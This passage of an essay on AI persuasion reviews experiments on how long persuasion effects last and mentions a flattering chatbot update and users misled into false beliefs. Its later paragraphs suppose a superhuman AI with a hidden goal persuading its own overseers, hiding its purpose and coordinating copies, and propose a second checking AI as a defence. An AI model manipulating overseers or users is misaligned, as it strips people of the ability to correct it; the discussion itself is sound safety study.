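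The argument is also hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the depth of people's relationships with it. These measures would be useful, but all of them could rise steadily under ordinary automation as well as in the early stages of disempowerment. A better warning sign would be if most people wanted to limit some use of AI and had the legal power to do so, but still could not.

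### Whether the harm can be undone

Safety researchers can reply that the harms measured so far are reversible. Someone misled by a chatbot can later learn the truth, and OpenAI withdrew an update that made its chatbot flatter users within days of releasing it. On this view, a superhuman persuader with its own aims is a different problem, because it would try to prevent anyone from correcting it.

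The evidence supports the first part of this reply for single conversations. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants who had talked to an expert or an AI five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

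Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations, such as daily use of the same assistant, make the effect last. Even a temporary effect can have permanent results. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, which could matter a great deal if they voted the next day. Some of the Claude users who acted on false beliefs lost money or damaged their relationships. These losses may be permanent for them, but they are not evidence that humanity is losing its ability to correct mistakes.

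In these experiments, a prompt told the AIs which positions to argue for. The same messages would presumably work as well if the AI had chosen the position itself, since the listener sees only the messages. The experiments therefore give some idea of how much an AI with its own aims could achieve in one short conversation. They don't test the abilities that would make it most dangerous, such as choosing whom to influence, hiding its purpose for months or coordinating thousands of copies.

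A superhuman AI system with a hidden goal could try to persuade the people who oversee it. An engineer who decides whether to release a model, or to let an agent change a power grid, may have to be persuaded only once, and it would help little if she changed her mind ten months later. In this case, the danger from the hidden goal depends on people's susceptibility to persuasion, which also makes them vulnerable to political chatbots.

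HCI offers some protection, but limiting the AI to short, slow messages would not be enough, because it was still as persuasive as coached debate champions under that limit. Developers could add a second AI that checks each claim or argues the other side. To test this, they could have overseers judge cases with known answers, with and without the second AI, while a persuasive AI argues for a wrong answer. If the second AI helped less as the persuasive AI improved, that would support the safety researchers' view that interaction design can't improve as fast as AI persuasion does.
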